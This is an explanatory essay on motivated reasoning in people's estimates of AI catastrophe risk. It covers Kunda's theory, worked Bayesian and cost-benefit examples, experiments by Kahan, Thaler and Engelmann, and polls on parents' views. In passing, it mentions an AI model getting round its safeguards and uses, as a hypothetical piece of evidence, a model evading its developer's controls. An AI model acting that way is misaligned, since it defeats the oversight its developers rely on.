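# Motivated reasoning in estimates of AI risk: parenthood, age, money and group loyalty

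## What is motivated reasoning, and what part of a view on AI can it distort?

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how they seek, weigh or remember evidence. Psychologists have argued about it for decades, mostly with examples from health, self-image and politics. People now often accuse each other of it in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where they disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how strictly governments should regulate it. Some say, for example, that parents see danger because they have children to lose, and that engineers at AI companies see little because their income depends on AI.

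In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was backing Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company with a public warning. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Neither interpretation helps establish whether 10% is roughly right. A motive can still distort a view, but whether it has done so depends on how it affected the reasoning and which part of the view is in dispute.

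### Kunda's account

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 review of several decades of experiments. Kunda defined motivation broadly, as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, and they tend to think longer, attend more closely and use more complex rules. People with a directional goal want a particular answer, and they draw on the beliefs and rules most likely to produce it. Many researchers now use the term "motivated reasoning" more narrowly. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) explains that it usually refers to cases in which directional goals are strong enough to outweigh the goal of being accurate.

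A person can want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion, and thinking harder does not guarantee less bias. Kunda suspected that wanting to be accurate might even increase such a person's bias, because they would use the extra thought to build a better case for the conclusion they want. Nobody had seriously tested this at the time. If she was right, the hours someone has spent thinking about AI risk are weak evidence that they are impartial.

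Kunda's most important claim is that people come to believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to construct a justification that would convince a dispassionate observer, and if they cannot find one, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. The bias comes from searching memory for facts and rules that support the preferred answer, without noticing that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different answer. The resulting shifts in belief are usually partial. In one set of experiments Kunda describes, people who had been persuaded that extraversion is useful rated themselves as more extraverted than people who had been persuaded that introversion is useful, but the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did.

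This suggests that motivated reasoning can shift a person's estimate of AI risk, but only within limits. An investor who wants AI to be safe may remember failed alarms about earlier technologies more readily than warnings that came true, and settle on a risk of 2% when a more even search would have led him to 5%. He probably wouldn't convince himself that the risk is zero.

### Confirmation bias, lying and differences in information

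Confirmation bias can occur without a wish for any particular conclusion, because people who test a hypothesis tend to look for cases that fit it whether or not they want it to be true. Kunda cites a study in which participants read about a person and later judged that person's suitability for a job. Those considering a job for an extravert recalled more extraverted behaviour, while those considering a job for an introvert recalled more introverted behaviour. In the same way, someone who expects an AI catastrophe can gather evidence for it while dreading it. Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning may still involve many of the same mental processes. Kunda thought it possible that a wish only leads people to ask whether what they want is true, and that they then test that hypothesis in the ordinary way.

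Lying differs in another way, because liars know they don't believe what they say. Motivated reasoners are sincere and, on Kunda's account, unaware that a goal has influenced their reasoning. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, raises both possibilities about AI forecasts in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She calls predictions "wishful", because desires influence people's outlook, and also doubts whether everyone who makes them believes them. The charge that Anthropic uses fear as marketing is a charge of insincerity. Proof that Hubinger believes his own figure would answer that charge, but not a charge of motivated reasoning.

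People's estimates may also differ because they know different things. An engineer who has watched a model get round its safeguards and a teacher who has never heard of such a case can reason equally well and reach different estimates. It is harder to distinguish motivated reasoning from the effect of a prior, the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing new evidence. Someone with good reason to think a claim unlikely is right to examine new evidence for it more sceptically, but to an observer this looks much like wishful dismissal. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people often already believe what they want to be true, in which case both explanations predict the same reaction. Experimenters have had to devise special designs to distinguish the two.

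### What p(doom) measures

The usual shorthand for a person's view of AI risk is p(doom), the probability they give that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term is informal, and people differ on which catastrophes count as comparable and by what date they would have to happen.

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% refers to the death of all humans within ten years. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked a panel of AI experts, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median answer for the period up to 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The same panel gave a median of 62% for a far smaller event by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100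 billion of damage. An expert could hold all three of the panel's median answers at once, and a journalist could quote any of them as "the risk from AI".

Definitions do not explain the whole spread, however. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. The organisers had adapted the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. The slight changes in wording and the advances in AI between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on this subject. Small changes in wording seem to matter less than such self-selection. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey randomly assigned researchers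 to three versions of a question about extinction, and every version produced a median of 5% or 10%.

Researchers who answer the same question also disagree with each other. In a December 2024 survey, reproduced in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. No method exists for settling which of them is closer to the truth. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable", but he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026) takes that remark as the starting point for *The problem with P(doom)*. He observes that the usual remedy for vague predictions, which is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, is of limited use when the event is human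 extinction.

Some critics reject numerical estimates of existential risk from AI altogether. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished in 2026, argues that no validated model or method supports these numbers and that governments should not act on them. One can accept the first claim without the second, since governments have to act on some view of the future anyway. The first claim matters for the study of bias because, as Hutmacher and colleagues report, motivated reasoning seems particularly common where information is ambiguous and easy to distort. If little constrains an estimate of AI catastrophe, wishes can easily shift it, whether it is 0.1% or 50%.

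People's wishes may also change how they interpret a probability without changing the number they give. Kunda raises this possibility when discussing experiments in which people seemed to expect the outcomes they wanted. Two people may agree that an event has a 60% chance, but depending on their hopes, one may take this to mean "slightly likely" and the other "somewhat likely". A p(doom) of 10% is at least as open to interpretation. Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

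### Probability, stakes and policy

A view on AI has at least three separable parts: the probability a person gives to a catastrophe, their stakes (how much they would gain or lose from the outcome), and the policies they support. People often infer one part from another, which is unreliable.

A simple rule connects them. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if nobody adopts the measure, r the share of that risk which the measure would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the measure in the same units as L. The measure prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, so it is worth its cost when

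p × r × L > C.

Suppose Ana and Ben are considering a safety rule under which each would lose 2 units. Both think the probability of catastrophe is 5%, and both expect the rule to remove 20% of that risk. Ana would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, so the rule's benefit to her is 0.05 × 0.20 × 100 = 1 unit. That is less than the 2 units she would lose under the rule, so she opposes it. Ben would lose 300 units in a catastrophe, so the rule's benefit to him is 3 units, and he supports it. They disagree about the rule even though they agree on the probabilities, and neither has to be biased.

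Rearranging the formula shows that a person should support the rule once p exceeds C ÷ (r × L), which is 10% for Ana and about 3.3% for Ben. If they share any estimate between those two values, Ben will support the rule and Ana will oppose it. If Ana's estimate were 12% and Ben's 4%, the rule would be worth 2.4 units to each of them, and both would support it even though her estimate is three times his. Differences over r and C can also change a person's position. Ben would oppose the rule if he thought it unenforceable, which would lower r, and so might anyone whose job it threatened, which would raise C.

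Opinion polls on AI are easy to misread for this reason. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 55% of American adults said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. These are views about policy, which a respondent could hold with a p(doom) of 1% or 50%. Someone might also favour a slowdown only because they worry about jobs.

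Probability estimates can also include assumptions about policy. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts about 24 risks under two scenarios. Assuming that things continue as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, they gave five risks a chance that high. Someone's low estimate may therefore reflect an expectation of regulation. The p in the rule has to be the probability without the measure, because otherwise the estimate already includes the measure's benefit.

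The formula also simplifies by treating a loss three times as large as exactly three times as important, and it does not specify whose losses belong in L. A citizen who judges a law by its effects on everybody would count everybody's losses, so having children of her own would make little difference to the total. If she votes to protect her family instead, she would use a different figure for L. One may object to that partiality on moral grounds, but it is not an error about AI.

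People can be factually wrong about their stakes. Véliz suggests that technology executives may overestimate how well their fortunes and bunkers protect them, while the people who carry most of the risk do not make the decisions. If she is right, the executives have underestimated L. Wishes could distort r and C similarly, for instance when supporters of a law overestimate how well it would work.

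### How a life situation can act on a view

Parenthood, age or a job at an AI company can influence a person's view by several routes, only some of which involve a distortion.

| Route | Example | Is it a distortion? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A new parent notices reports of danger that a friend scrolls past | Only if the parent overlooks the other evidence and makes no allowance for that |
| Choice of sources | An employee reads mostly colleagues who share the company's outlook | Yes, if the employee treats them as a fair sample |
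| Standard of proof | A reader picks holes in unwelcome studies and lets welcome ones pass | Yes, if the wish alone explains the difference |
| Stakes | A parent has more to lose in a catastrophe | No; L changes, and p should stay where it was |
| Real knowledge | An engineer has seen how AI systems fail | No; this is evidence |

The evidence is stronger for some of these routes to distortion than for others. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people remembered information that fit their views better than information that didn't, but the effect was small and varied between studies. People also tend to choose sources that agree with them, although they sometimes seek out the other side to understand how people with different views see the world. Hutmacher and colleagues regard evaluating evidence unevenly as the clearest example of motivated reasoning. People can use different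 arguments for welcome and unwelcome findings, or simply spend more effort evaluating the unwelcome ones.

The effects of high stakes and of motivated reasoning are also easiest to confuse in the standard of proof a person sets. A parent who wants precautions based on weak evidence may be entirely reasonable, because a large loss (L) justifies action even at a low probability (p). The parent would be mistaken to treat that evidence as stronger because so much depends on it.

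A person's circumstances usually affect her estimate in several ways at once. A job at an AI company brings real knowledge, a one-sided circle of colleagues and a financial interest, so the fact that someone works there is a reason both to take her estimate more seriously and to discount it.

### Fear can push an estimate either way

Fear can raise or lower a person's estimate of danger. It may lower the estimate through denial, a form of wishful thinking in which people judge an outcome less probable because they fear it. On Kunda's account, alarm can signal that something is wrong, and the person then looks for conditions under which the feared thing would not be true. She describes two experiments in which researchers told some participants that they had an enzyme deficiency, which the researchers had invented. Those participants rated the condition as less serious, and the test as less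 accurate, than participants who were told they did not have it. Kunda warns that people who think of themselves as healthy have some reason to doubt such a test, but her own studies of coffee drinkers, which tried to control for prior beliefs, pointed to the same conclusion.

Fear can also make people vigilant. A frightened parent who keeps asking whether AI could harm her child will find ways it could, because people tend to look for cases that fit the question they are asking. Her estimate of the risk may then be too high. This goes beyond Kunda's argument, which concerns conclusions that people want to reach. Few parents want to conclude that their children are in danger, so such vigilance is closer to confirmation bias than to motivated reasoning in the strict sense, unless the parent also wants something else, such as to justify a decision she has already made. The extra searching may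 also do no harm, if it turns up real evidence and she weighs it fairly.

Fear could plausibly raise or lower a parent's estimate of AI risk, so it can be used to explain any estimate after the fact. A critic can attribute a mother's high estimate to vigilance and a father's low one to denial. The explanation is testable only if the critic specifies in advance whose estimates fear will shift, in which direction, and compared with what.

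## How do experiments separate motivated reasoning from honest disagreement?

Two people can read the same evidence, make no mistakes, and end up disagreeing more. This makes motivated reasoning hard to detect, because people often treat growing disagreement as proof that one side is biased.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows how this happens. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

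odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Carla puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and Dev puts it at 40%. Both read that an AI model has evaded its developer's controls, and both give the incident a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning they think it is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Carla's odds rise from 5/95 to 15/95, a probability of about 14%. Dev's odds rise from 40/60 to 120/60, a probability of about 67%. The gap between them grows from 35 percentage points to about 53, although they interpreted the incident in the same way.

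The gap narrows again if evidence keeps arriving. After five independent incidents of the same strength, Carla's estimate would be about 93% and Dev's above 99%. Where strong evidence is scarce, unbiased people can disagree widely for a long time.

People may also reasonably trust different sources. If the report comes from an AI company, Carla may suspect that such companies publish alarming stories to make their products look powerful. She would consider the report equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and she stays at 5%. If Dev trusts the company and moves to 67%, the gap becomes 62 points. Whether Carla's suspicion is reasonable depends on the company's record, which someone could check.

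The economist Michael Thaler explains in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) that comparing two people's beliefs at a single point in time cannot show whether they started from different priors, heard from different sources or distorted what they heard. To isolate the distortion, an experimenter has to change what people want to be true while keeping their honest reasons for belief the same.

### The motivated numeracy experiment

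*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reports a well-known experiment on whether people misread numbers that conflict with their politics. The researchers showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from a fictional study and asked what the results supported. They wanted to compare two explanations of why the public keeps arguing about risks even when there is good evidence about them. One explanation is that people don't understand the evidence. If so, those who are better with numbers should disagree less.

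The rival explanation was identity-protective cognition, in which people judge evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group or their self-image. Kahan and colleagues argue that an ordinary citizen's opinion on climate change or guns has almost no effect on policy, but a person whose opinion offends friends and colleagues can lose their trust and even lose work. People who are good with numbers have the same incentive to agree with their group and are better able to interpret evidence in its favor, so this explanation predicts more disagreement between opposing groups among them than among less numerate people.

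Some participants saw results for a new skin cream, while others saw the same numbers presented as results for cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings, so the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or ban had helped and sometimes that it had made things worse. Each participant saw one version.

The table was hard to read correctly. The following one, with invented numbers, works in the same way:

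| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 150 | 50 |
| Did not use the cream | 85 | 15 |

The cream seems to have done harm, because 75% of the patients who used it got better, compared with 85% of those who didn't use it. Someone in a hurry may compare counts instead and conclude that the cream works, either because 150 users got better and only 50 didn't, or because 150 patients got better with the cream and only 85 without it. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts led to the wrong answer, which 59% of participants gave.

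With the skin cream, more numerate participants did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. About 75% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. With the gun ban, that figure fell to 57%, and participants did better when the correct answer suited their political side than when it suited the other side. In the researchers' statistical model, this gap was 25 percentage points among people who had answered three questions correctly on a numeracy test, and 45 points among people who had answered seven correctly.

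Numerate participants seem to have used their skill selectively. When the data showed that the ban had increased crime, highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to interpret the data correctly. When the data showed that the ban had reduced crime, the advantage was only 3 points. For liberals, the advantage was 32 points when the correct answer suited their politics and 11 when it didn't. Kahan and colleagues infer that numerate people accepted a quick reading of the data if they liked the result and did the harder calculation if they didn't. This would fit Kunda's suspicion that people can use extra thought to build a better case for a conclusion they prefer.

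The claim about skill is less secure than the rest of the result. In the original data, the 20-point increase in the partisan gap had a margin of error of 16 points. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment on immigration with 746 people in Western Europe. They again found that people's outlook affected how they read the numbers, but found no evidence that the most numerate participants were more polarised.

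Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate the effect while testing a way to reduce bias. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their study was close enough to the original to count as a convincing replication. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) used tables about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism, with a skin cream again as the neutral case. Participants' first attempts were more accurate when the correct conclusion agreed with their beliefs.

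Together, these experiments support the claim that people read numbers less accurately when the result is unwelcome, but they give much weaker support to the claim that numerical skill makes this worse. So an AI researcher's technical ability is a poor reason to assume she is especially biased, though it doesn't guarantee that she is impartial.

### Prior beliefs as a rival explanation

Even the basic effect does not prove that a wish was responsible, because Kahan and colleagues could randomly assign the tables but not people's politics. Conservatives and liberals differ in their loyalties and also in their prior beliefs about whether gun bans work.

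Here too, a strong prior can be mistaken for motivated reasoning. A participant with no political loyalties who expects such bans to increase crime may recheck the table only if a quick look suggests that crime fell. She would then make the same errors as a motivated reasoner, but because of what she expected rather than what she wanted.

An unplanned result in the same experiment suggests that expectations did matter. Participants with average politics and average numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed the ban had increased crime than when it had reduced crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many participants, whatever their politics, expected the ban to be ineffective. If an expectation can produce a difference that large, different expectations could also produce part of the gap between liberals and conservatives.

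According to Thaler, several researchers, including Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, argue that psychologists overstate the role of motivated reasoning. They think explanations without a motive, such as lazy thinking or a general reluctance to change one's mind, matter far more. Thaler accepts that this may be true when ordinary updating and motivated reasoning both occur. Earlier experiments had not settled the question. He lists eight studies in which participants received partly informative good or bad news. In three, people responded more strongly to good news, and in the other five they did not.

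Thaler's model shows why the two are so hard to tell apart. He adds a term for motivation to Bayes' rule, which in logarithms becomes

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × m.

Here m is how much more the person would like the claim to be true than false, and φ is how susceptible she is to such wishes, with zero meaning unbiased. Suppose Dev, who started at 40%, really thinks the incident is only twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, but a wish to see his earlier warnings confirmed multiplies his odds by a further 1.5. He ends at 67%. An unbiased person who started at 40% and thought the incident three times as likely would also end at 67%, and nobody could tell the two apart by their answers.

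A participant may also work out the table correctly but give the answer that favours her party. She has then misreported her belief, and motivated reasoning has not changed it. Paying people for correct answers reduces the temptation to misreport, although it may also make them think harder.

### Telling people that their own guess is too high or too low

Thaler gave people a message from which an unbiased person would learn nothing about the reliability of its source. He began by asking factual questions with numerical answers. In one, he told participants that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Each participant gave the median of her beliefs, a number she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

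She then saw a message saying that the true answer was greater than her guess, or that it was less. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always correct, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Thaler did not reveal the source, but asked participants how likely it was that the message came from True News, and rewarded accurate judgements with a better chance of a $10 bonus.

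Suppose a participant guesses 60, having said that the answer is equally likely to be above or below her guess, and is then told that the answer is "greater". True News would send this message if the answer is above 60, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below 60, so by her own estimate each had a one-half chance of sending it. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so the message should not change her view of the source. The same is true of "less".

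This holds whatever her prior is. A Republican who guessed 60 and a Democrat who guessed 45 would each receive a message about their own guess, and neither would have an honest reason to trust "greater" more than "less". A general reluctance to update cannot explain a preference for one message either, because a stubborn person would treat both the same way.

A motivated reasoner, by contrast, would trust the message she wanted to hear. Thaler assumed that Republicans would prefer to hear that the murder rate was higher under Obama and Democrats that it was lower, and made similar assumptions about eight other political topics, including climate change, refugees and gun laws. He ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analysed the 987 participants who passed his attention checks. On average, they thought messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than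 messages against it (standard error 0.6 points). The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, their trust fell between the two. Thaler obtained the same main results in a preregistered replication a year later.

The messages also affected what people believed about the topics themselves. Participants were more likely to move their guesses away from the average guess than towards it, even though the messages contained no useful information. After controlling for party preference, Thaler found no sizeable differences between demographic groups. That result concerns political questions, so age could still matter for beliefs about AI.

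If people's judgements centred on 50%, a gap of 9 points would mean that they gave welcome messages a 54.5% chance of being true and unwelcome ones 45.5%, as if a welcome message were real evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. This is much less than the difference between Carla's prior and Dev's, but small distortions can add up. If an investor who wants AI to be safe started with a p(doom) of 5%, read ten reassuring but worthless articles, and treated each as evidence of this strength, his estimate would fall below 1%. This assumes that he makes the same mistake every time and never corrects it, which Thaler's result does not establish.

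One weakness of Thaler's design is that it relies on people reporting their true medians. If Republicans tended to name a number below the one they had in mind, they would have an honest reason to trust "greater". Thaler checked for misreporting by people with lopsided beliefs and found that it did not drive his results. Another possibility is harder to rule out: some participants may have guessed quickly and thought properly only after seeing the message. A Republican who has read many stories about rising crime might remember them at that point and raise her estimate without any wish to do so.

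The experiment also tests two assumptions at once: that people's wishes distort their judgement, and that the experimenter knows what those wishes are. Political partisans' wishes are fairly easy to predict, but with parents or AI engineers, a null result could mean either that they were unbiased or that the experimenter had guessed their wishes wrongly.

### Threatening people with shocks and losses

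Experimenters can avoid this guesswork by creating the wish in the laboratory. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) did this in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* by threatening people with something unpleasant. In their first experiment, 60 participants in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. On some trials a left tilt could lead to an electric shock, and on others a right tilt could. If the dangerous pattern appeared, participants had a one-in-three chance of a shock, whatever they answered.

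Participants could not protect themselves by giving the "safe" answer, and they could earn money by being accurate. The researchers also varied which tilt was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" could not explain the results. Each person faced both conditions, so differences between people in politics, knowledge or eyesight could not explain them either. The researchers measured wishful thinking as the difference between a participant's accuracy on safe patterns and on dangerous ones. They also looked for an illusion of control, in which people believe that naming the safe pattern will prevent the shock, and found evidence against it.

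Three further experiments took place online and used the threat of losing money.

| Participants | Threat | Task | Loss of accuracy on dangerous patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Electric shock | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 4.1 points |
| 221 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 16.5 points |
| 426 | Loss of £1 | Judge the overall tilt of eight patterns | 4.3 points |
| 407 | Loss of £1 | Say whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | 8.5 points |

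Across the four experiments, participants were right 78.1% of the time on safe patterns and 69.8% on dangerous ones, a difference of 8.3 points. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing.

Clearer evidence reduced wishful thinking. In the shock experiment, the difference was about 2.5 points for easy and moderately difficult patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. Wishful thinking also increased with difficulty in the other three experiments.

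Larger rewards for accuracy did much less. Engelmann and colleagues raised the reward up to 200-fold, from £0.05 to £10. Participants took longer and said they concentrated harder, but in the tilt experiments they became neither more accurate nor less wishful, even though their bias cost them money. With £8 at stake, participants in the second experiment were right on 60.3% of dangerous patterns, compared with 71.2% when no loss was possible.

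The dot experiment suggests when rewards can help. Participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Among those who said they sometimes counted, a larger reward reduced wishful thinking. Those who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no statistically significant wishful thinking. That group had only 36 people, who had chosen to count and so may have differed from the others in other ways. The pattern still makes sense, because a reward reduces bias if it leads people to get better evidence and has little effect if they can only look harder at the same unclear evidence.

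Before the experiments, the researchers had described wishful thinking as a trade between comfort and accuracy. In their model its size is

W = 2σqZ ÷ (M + 2λ),

where σ is how prone the person is to anxiety, q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, Z is how bad the shock would be, M is the reward for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of self-deception, which grows as the evidence becomes clearer. According to this formula, a bigger threat should increase wishful thinking and a bigger reward should always reduce it.

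The results for clarity fit the model, but those for rewards and threats did not. When the researchers raised the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, participants' reported anxiety rose from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but wishful thinking rose by only about 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers therefore propose that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence, but no further. This is close to Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it.

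People seem to think more wishfully when they fear a loss than when they hope for a gain. In a fifth experiment, 600 participants all faced the same expected earnings of £8, described to half of them as losses from an initial £16 and to the other half as gains from nothing. The loss group showed about 14 points of wishful thinking. The gain group was about 5 points more accurate when the pattern meant no gain, which looks like pessimism. Some may have been hedging, since a correct "no gain" answer could still earn them the accuracy bonus. Engelmann and colleagues think the difference between the groups helps explain why earlier laboratory studies, which mostly offered gains, found little wishful thinking.

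Participants also differed in how much they engaged in wishful thinking, and these differences were fairly stable. The correlation between a participant's wishful thinking in one half of the trials and in the other half was about 0.5. Most participants showed some wishful thinking, but others were consistently pessimistic. We therefore can't infer much about any particular person from the average effect of fear.

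### What carries over to AI risk

People estimate AI risk under conditions similar in several ways to those in which Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking. The possible outcome is a loss, it can cause anxiety, and the evidence is ambiguous. Participants in the experiments also did not learn after each trial whether they had been right, just as nobody will soon learn whether a p(doom) of 5% was too low. If the same process affects beliefs about AI, frightened people will tend to underestimate the danger. In *Making the future too bright* (2024), a University of Amsterdam press release about the experiments, two of the researchers suggest that similar optimism occurs with climate change, financial markets and people's own health.

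Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of the effect depended heavily on context and is unlikely to predict what happens in any particular application. Adding 8.3 points to an anxious person's p(doom) would therefore make no sense. Similarly, the small effect of raising a loss to £5 does not rule out greater bias when the lives of people's children are at stake.

The laboratory threat also differed from AI risk in ways that could change the direction of the bias. Participants waited up to eight seconds for a shock they could not prevent, so noticing the danger did not help them. Someone who fears AI can vote, campaign or change jobs, and may keep looking for signs of danger because noticing them is useful. The experiments on political beliefs are limited in a different way, because Kahan and colleagues think identity-protective cognition occurs only when a belief has become a sign of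 group membership, which they regard as rare. Whether beliefs about AI have become such signs would need to be tested separately.

Another difference is that the experimenters knew the right answers. Pilditch (2024) notes in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* that psychologists have often studied reasoning through controlled tasks with known probabilities, and that critics object that real uncertainty is often too complex to fit them. Nobody knows the correct p(doom), so an experiment could show that people evaluate news about AI unevenly, but not how far their final estimates are from the truth.

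Thaler's method suits that narrower purpose because it works for almost any factual question with a numerical answer. An experimenter could ask parents and childless adults of similar age what the median AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey said about the risk of extinction. Participants would each give a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They would then be told that the answer was "greater" or "less" than their number, and judge whether to believe it. Parents should trust "greater" more than childless adults do if parenthood makes people vigilant, and trust "less" more if it leads to denial.

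The same approach could test beliefs about automation. Translators might guess how many of 100 documents an AI system had translated without a serious error. Those who fear for their jobs might hope for a low number, while those who have built a business around AI tools might hope for a high one. The experimenter would have to ask about these hopes beforehand, because otherwise almost any explanation could fit the results.

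Nobody can assign children or careers at random, but an experimenter could assign a financial interest. Half the participants might receive money they would lose if an AI system failed a safety test, and the other half money they would lose if it passed. All would then examine the same ambiguous examples of the system's behaviour and estimate its chance of passing. They would receive a separate payment for accuracy and have no influence on the test. If the people who would keep their money after a pass gave higher estimates, expertise or earlier beliefs could not explain the difference, because random assignment would balance these across large enough groups. The experiment would separate the effect of money from the effect of knowledge gained by working at an AI company, although a small one-off payment is a poor substitute for a salary and shares.

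## Do parents see AI as more dangerous than other adults do?

Reports in the American press in September 2026 gave the impression that parents see AI as more dangerous than other adults do. In the week of Coxon's public warning, two parents at a field hockey game asked Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman whose daughter was playing, what was going on with AI, according to Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*. Later that month, *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report by Shammas (2026), described how Molly Kinder saw the warnings on social media while walking home from her children's school. Kinder had founded an organisation that studies AI's effects on jobs and knew the subject well, but this time, she said, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother."

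A longer version of the report, which the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg published in translation, also describes a therapist from North Carolina. She travelled to Washington with Pause AI US, a group that wants to stop development of the most advanced AI. She met staff of her representatives in Congress, held up a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter, asked what they were doing about the threat, and ended every meeting in tears.

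These accounts show how much parents have to lose and, in the therapist's case, which policy she supports, but not that parents think a catastrophe is more likely than other people do. Someone who puts the risk at 2% can react "as a mother" just as strongly as someone who puts it at 20%.

The parents in the report also differ. Julie Scelfo, a mother of three who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, worries more about what technology does to children's education and mental health, and wants to deal with harms that are already happening. A writer near Philadelphia with a three-year-old son describes the danger as a constant quiet noise at the back of her mind, but says she has to believe that her family has a future. Her belief could be wishful thinking or a sensible way to live with a risk she can't control.

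Journalists could find stories about frightened parents even if parents were no more worried than everyone else. By early September, according to the CNN report, polls had found that 64% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival. If the same share of parents think so, a reporter looking for frightened parents has millions to choose from. A congressman at a children's hockey game will mostly meet parents, whether or not they worry more than other adults. The Hindustan Times article also mentions churchgoers in Miami, customers of a medical software company and an executive's parents in their eighties, all of whom had been asking about the dangers of AI.

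### What YouGov found

Parents of children under 18 were more positive about AI than other adults in two American polls by the polling company YouGov. It surveyed 1,099 adults between 31 March and 2 April 2026, and another 1,082 between 1 and 5 April.

| | Parents of under-18s | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Feel hopeful about advances in AI | 34% | 21% |
| Feel excited about them | 28% | 13% |
| Feel curious about them | 39% | 29% |
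| Expect AI to affect their own lives positively | 44% | 27% |
| Have a great deal of trust in AI to give accurate information | 21% | 8% |
| Have a great deal of trust in AI to make ethical decisions | 12% | 4% |
| Think it a bad idea for parents to let their children use AI tools | 42% | 58% |

Parents were also less likely than Americans overall to think AI would worsen the education of children born this year (37% compared with 51%).

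Parents' greater hope about AI does not necessarily mean they worry less, however. In the first survey, YouGov (2026) let people choose as many words as they liked to describe their feelings about AI, so a parent could choose both "hopeful" and "concerned". Of all adults, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned", but YouGov's article compares parents with other adults only on the positive words. Parents may have both stronger positive feelings and stronger negative feelings about AI than other adults do.

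Fathers were more positive than mothers on three questions about AI and bringing up children. Of fathers, 42% thought it a good idea for parents to ask AI tools for parenting advice, compared with 32% of mothers. Similarly, 37% of fathers and 24% of mothers thought it a good idea to let children use the tools, and 24% of fathers but 12% of mothers expected AI to do parenting more good than harm. Fathers and mothers were about equally likely to object. Asking AI for parenting advice was a bad idea according to 40% of each group, and 42% of fathers and 43% of mothers said the same about letting children use it. Fewer mothers than fathers supported asking for advice mostly because more mothers were unsure.

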